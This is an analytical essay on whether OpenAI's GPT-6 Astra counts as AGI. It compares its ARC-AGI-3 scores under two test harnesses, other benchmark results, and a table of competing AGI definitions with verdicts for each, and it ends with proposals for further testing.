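Marcus replied to Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", then accuses him of unfairly switching to a harder standard. Marcus had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Forrester is right that several of these tasks are closer to superintelligence. But Marcus published the list at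 the end of 2024, so he did not devise it to exclude Astra.

Some of the doubters also have interests at stake. Marcus could lose a bet if AI advances fast enough, and Goertzel has spent decades on other approaches to AGI. ARC Prize designs tests that machines fail, and would have less to do if it declared the gap closed. Like Nvidia's investment, these interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show that anyone is wrong.

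Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the question as posed. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That is a better reason to withhold a verdict than to answer no. If nobody can measure AGI, Walsh's answer is no better supported than Huang's opposite one.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

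ARC Prize tested Astra on its unfamiliar games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

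| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranges from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting, but with the adapter it hardly changes. This suggests Astra could work out nearly all the games at any setting, and lost most of its points because it had to continue from its own notes.

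Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage did the same. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

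Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. ARC Prize's account does not support this for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter changes what the model can remember and gives it no hints about the games. In July, before Astra existed, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was holding Sol back, and showed Sol solving all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize now reports scores both with and without the adapter.

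Comparing the models themselves requires the Standard harness score, because the adapter's features differ from one company to another. The adapter score shows what an AI system can do for its users, who get the model together with its memory features. Neither score measures the model alone, because even the Standard harness is software that passes the model its notes and the game.

Neither condition allows an exact comparison with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had no scratch pad but could remember what they had just tried. The adapter comes closer to those conditions than the Standard harness does. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed a level, so on those levels Astra used fewer actions than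 most of those who succeeded. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four newer systems above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3: Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which scored 100. The list does not give the harness. Anyone who took Astra's score as proof of AGI would have to accept these four as AGI too. A high score on one test also does not guarantee a high score on another. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

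### Mathematics and office work

Most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI, which ran Astra on many published tests and reported its best score on each at any level of effort. The next table shows some of the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, along with scores for Astra's predecessor and a rival Anthropic model where OpenAI gives them.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
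|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | – |
| AutomationBench | Automating work with several steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

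Astra is strongest in mathematics, where it has contributed to new research as well as done well on tests. Mathematicians had known for years that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a result about unusually *large* gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

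Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result does not count for Astra in the same way. The AGI Society explains that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then helped formalize and verify it.

The results for office work are weaker. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still got only 41.4 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, did better on the expert questions and on the combined index, so someone who called Astra AGI because of its score on that index would have to call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

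These tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they are hard to use with a definition based on human performance. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench would be better than human if experienced office workers scored 30 percent under the same conditions, but if they scored 95 percent, Astra would be far from replacing them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the results with OpenAI's charter and concludes that Astra comes closer than earlier OpenAI models to the autonomy the charter requires. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open whether Astra meets the requirement.

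### The verdict under each definition

The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed ones. The scores it quotes match those that OpenAI and ARC Prize published. Its entries for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test are less reliable because they are marked "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that they rely on earlier OpenAI models. In the same report, the Society warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test but GPT-4o did not, so a capable GPT model would not necessarily pass.

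The next table therefore includes only what Astra itself has done. "No threshold" means the definition does not specify exactly what would satisfy it.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence for Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Attempt any task a user describes | Does mathematics, games, code and office work | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Enough breadth and depth, judged by clear cases | Expert mathematics and competent work in other fields | Met, by their reading of the cases |
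| Surveys of AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers, unaided | People play ARC-AGI-3 for less money | Not met |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do people's jobs, from programmer to roofer's helper | Works only through a computer | Not met for the whole list |
| Turing test | Seem as human as a person in conversation | Only earlier GPT models took it | Undetermined: no evidence |
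| Legg | Beat a typical person at virtually all cognitive tasks | No comparison this broad | Undetermined: no evidence |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Human parity in one kind of game, with the adapter | Undetermined: too little evidence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten mental abilities | No published total | Undetermined: no evidence |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Get hired unrecognized for half of all jobs, by money | No trials | Undetermined: no evidence |
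| Huang in March 2026 | Create a billion-dollar company | No such company | Undetermined: no evidence |
| Reported 2023 contract | Be able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Only forecasts | Undetermined: no evidence |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Helped formalize one proof | Undetermined: no ruling yet |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass four tests, including assembling a model car | No result for the car | Undetermined: no evidence |
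| Legg and Hutter | Earn high rewards across all computable environments | No estimate | Undetermined: no threshold |
| DeepMind's levels | Reach some level at most tasks | Too few comparisons with skilled adults | Undetermined: no threshold |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match people in ten faculties | No profile | Undetermined: no threshold |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% and 59.3% on tests of office work, without human scores | Undetermined: no threshold |
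| OpenAI's looser description | Be "generally smarter than humans" | Excellent on some tests, behind rivals on others | Undetermined: no threshold |

Astra clearly fails two definitions because their requirements are very broad. Under the surveys' definition, it fails if people can do even one task more cheaply. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, while the run in which Astra scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000. For that money, people could have completed more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains. Nilsson's full list includes physical jobs, which Astra cannot do without a body. Its office work would matter more under his looser requirement that a system do *many* of the things people do.

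Older models had already met both definitions that Astra meets, according to the people who proposed them. Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first machines that mastered language, and Chen and colleagues reached their verdict in February. They can reasonably say that AGI is here, but neither definition supports Huang's claim that it arrived with Astra.

Astra would probably not qualify as AGI if someone applied Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a low score in that one domain would be enough to exclude Astra. The result isn't certain because OpenAI has changed how its models' memory works. In Codex, the company's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window (the text it can work with at once) is full, and can search earlier text.

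### What more testing would settle

Researchers could easily test Walsh's prediction by asking teachers to list a hundred tasks that nearly every eight-year-old can do at a computer, then giving those tasks to Astra and to a class of children. One task that the children reliably managed and Astra reliably failed would prove Walsh right and show that ARC Prize's gap remains open. But it would not show that Astra failed Legg's definition, because "virtually all" allows a few failures.

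Researchers could also have office workers take AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, and have independent graders run Hendrycks and colleagues' ten tests on Astra. The workers' scores would show whether 41.4 percent is good or bad by human standards, which is what most readers of the charter want to know. Answering yes or no under the charter would still require agreement on what counts as "most" work.

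Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are both already known, and no further test can decide which is the right basis for calling it AGI. People who want to know whether the model can manage with a minimal interface will choose the first, and people who want to know what OpenAI's whole system can do will choose the second.

Nobody disputes that Astra has read far more than any person. Bach, like Chollet, thinks this counts against its intelligence, but an employer who only needs the work done may not care. Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold for AGI at all, and a better score on office tasks would not settle that question.

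Goertzel's objection is partly a factual claim. He may mean that Astra can do nothing a capable researcher could not do alone. The work on prime gaps is evidence against that, although people took part in it and he was describing his own use of the model. He may also mean that Astra lacks a creative spark even when it finds something new, but no one can test for a spark until he defines it.

The disagreement over learning is also partly about facts and partly about definitions. Brockman told Stratechery that it does not matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them on a scratchpad, so long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Burnell and colleagues would largely agree, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not. A long trial in an office could show whether Astra's notes help it make fewer mistakes. If they did not, Astra would fail by Brockman's standard too. The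 two sides could still disagree, if the notes did help, about whether the improvement was the right kind of learning.
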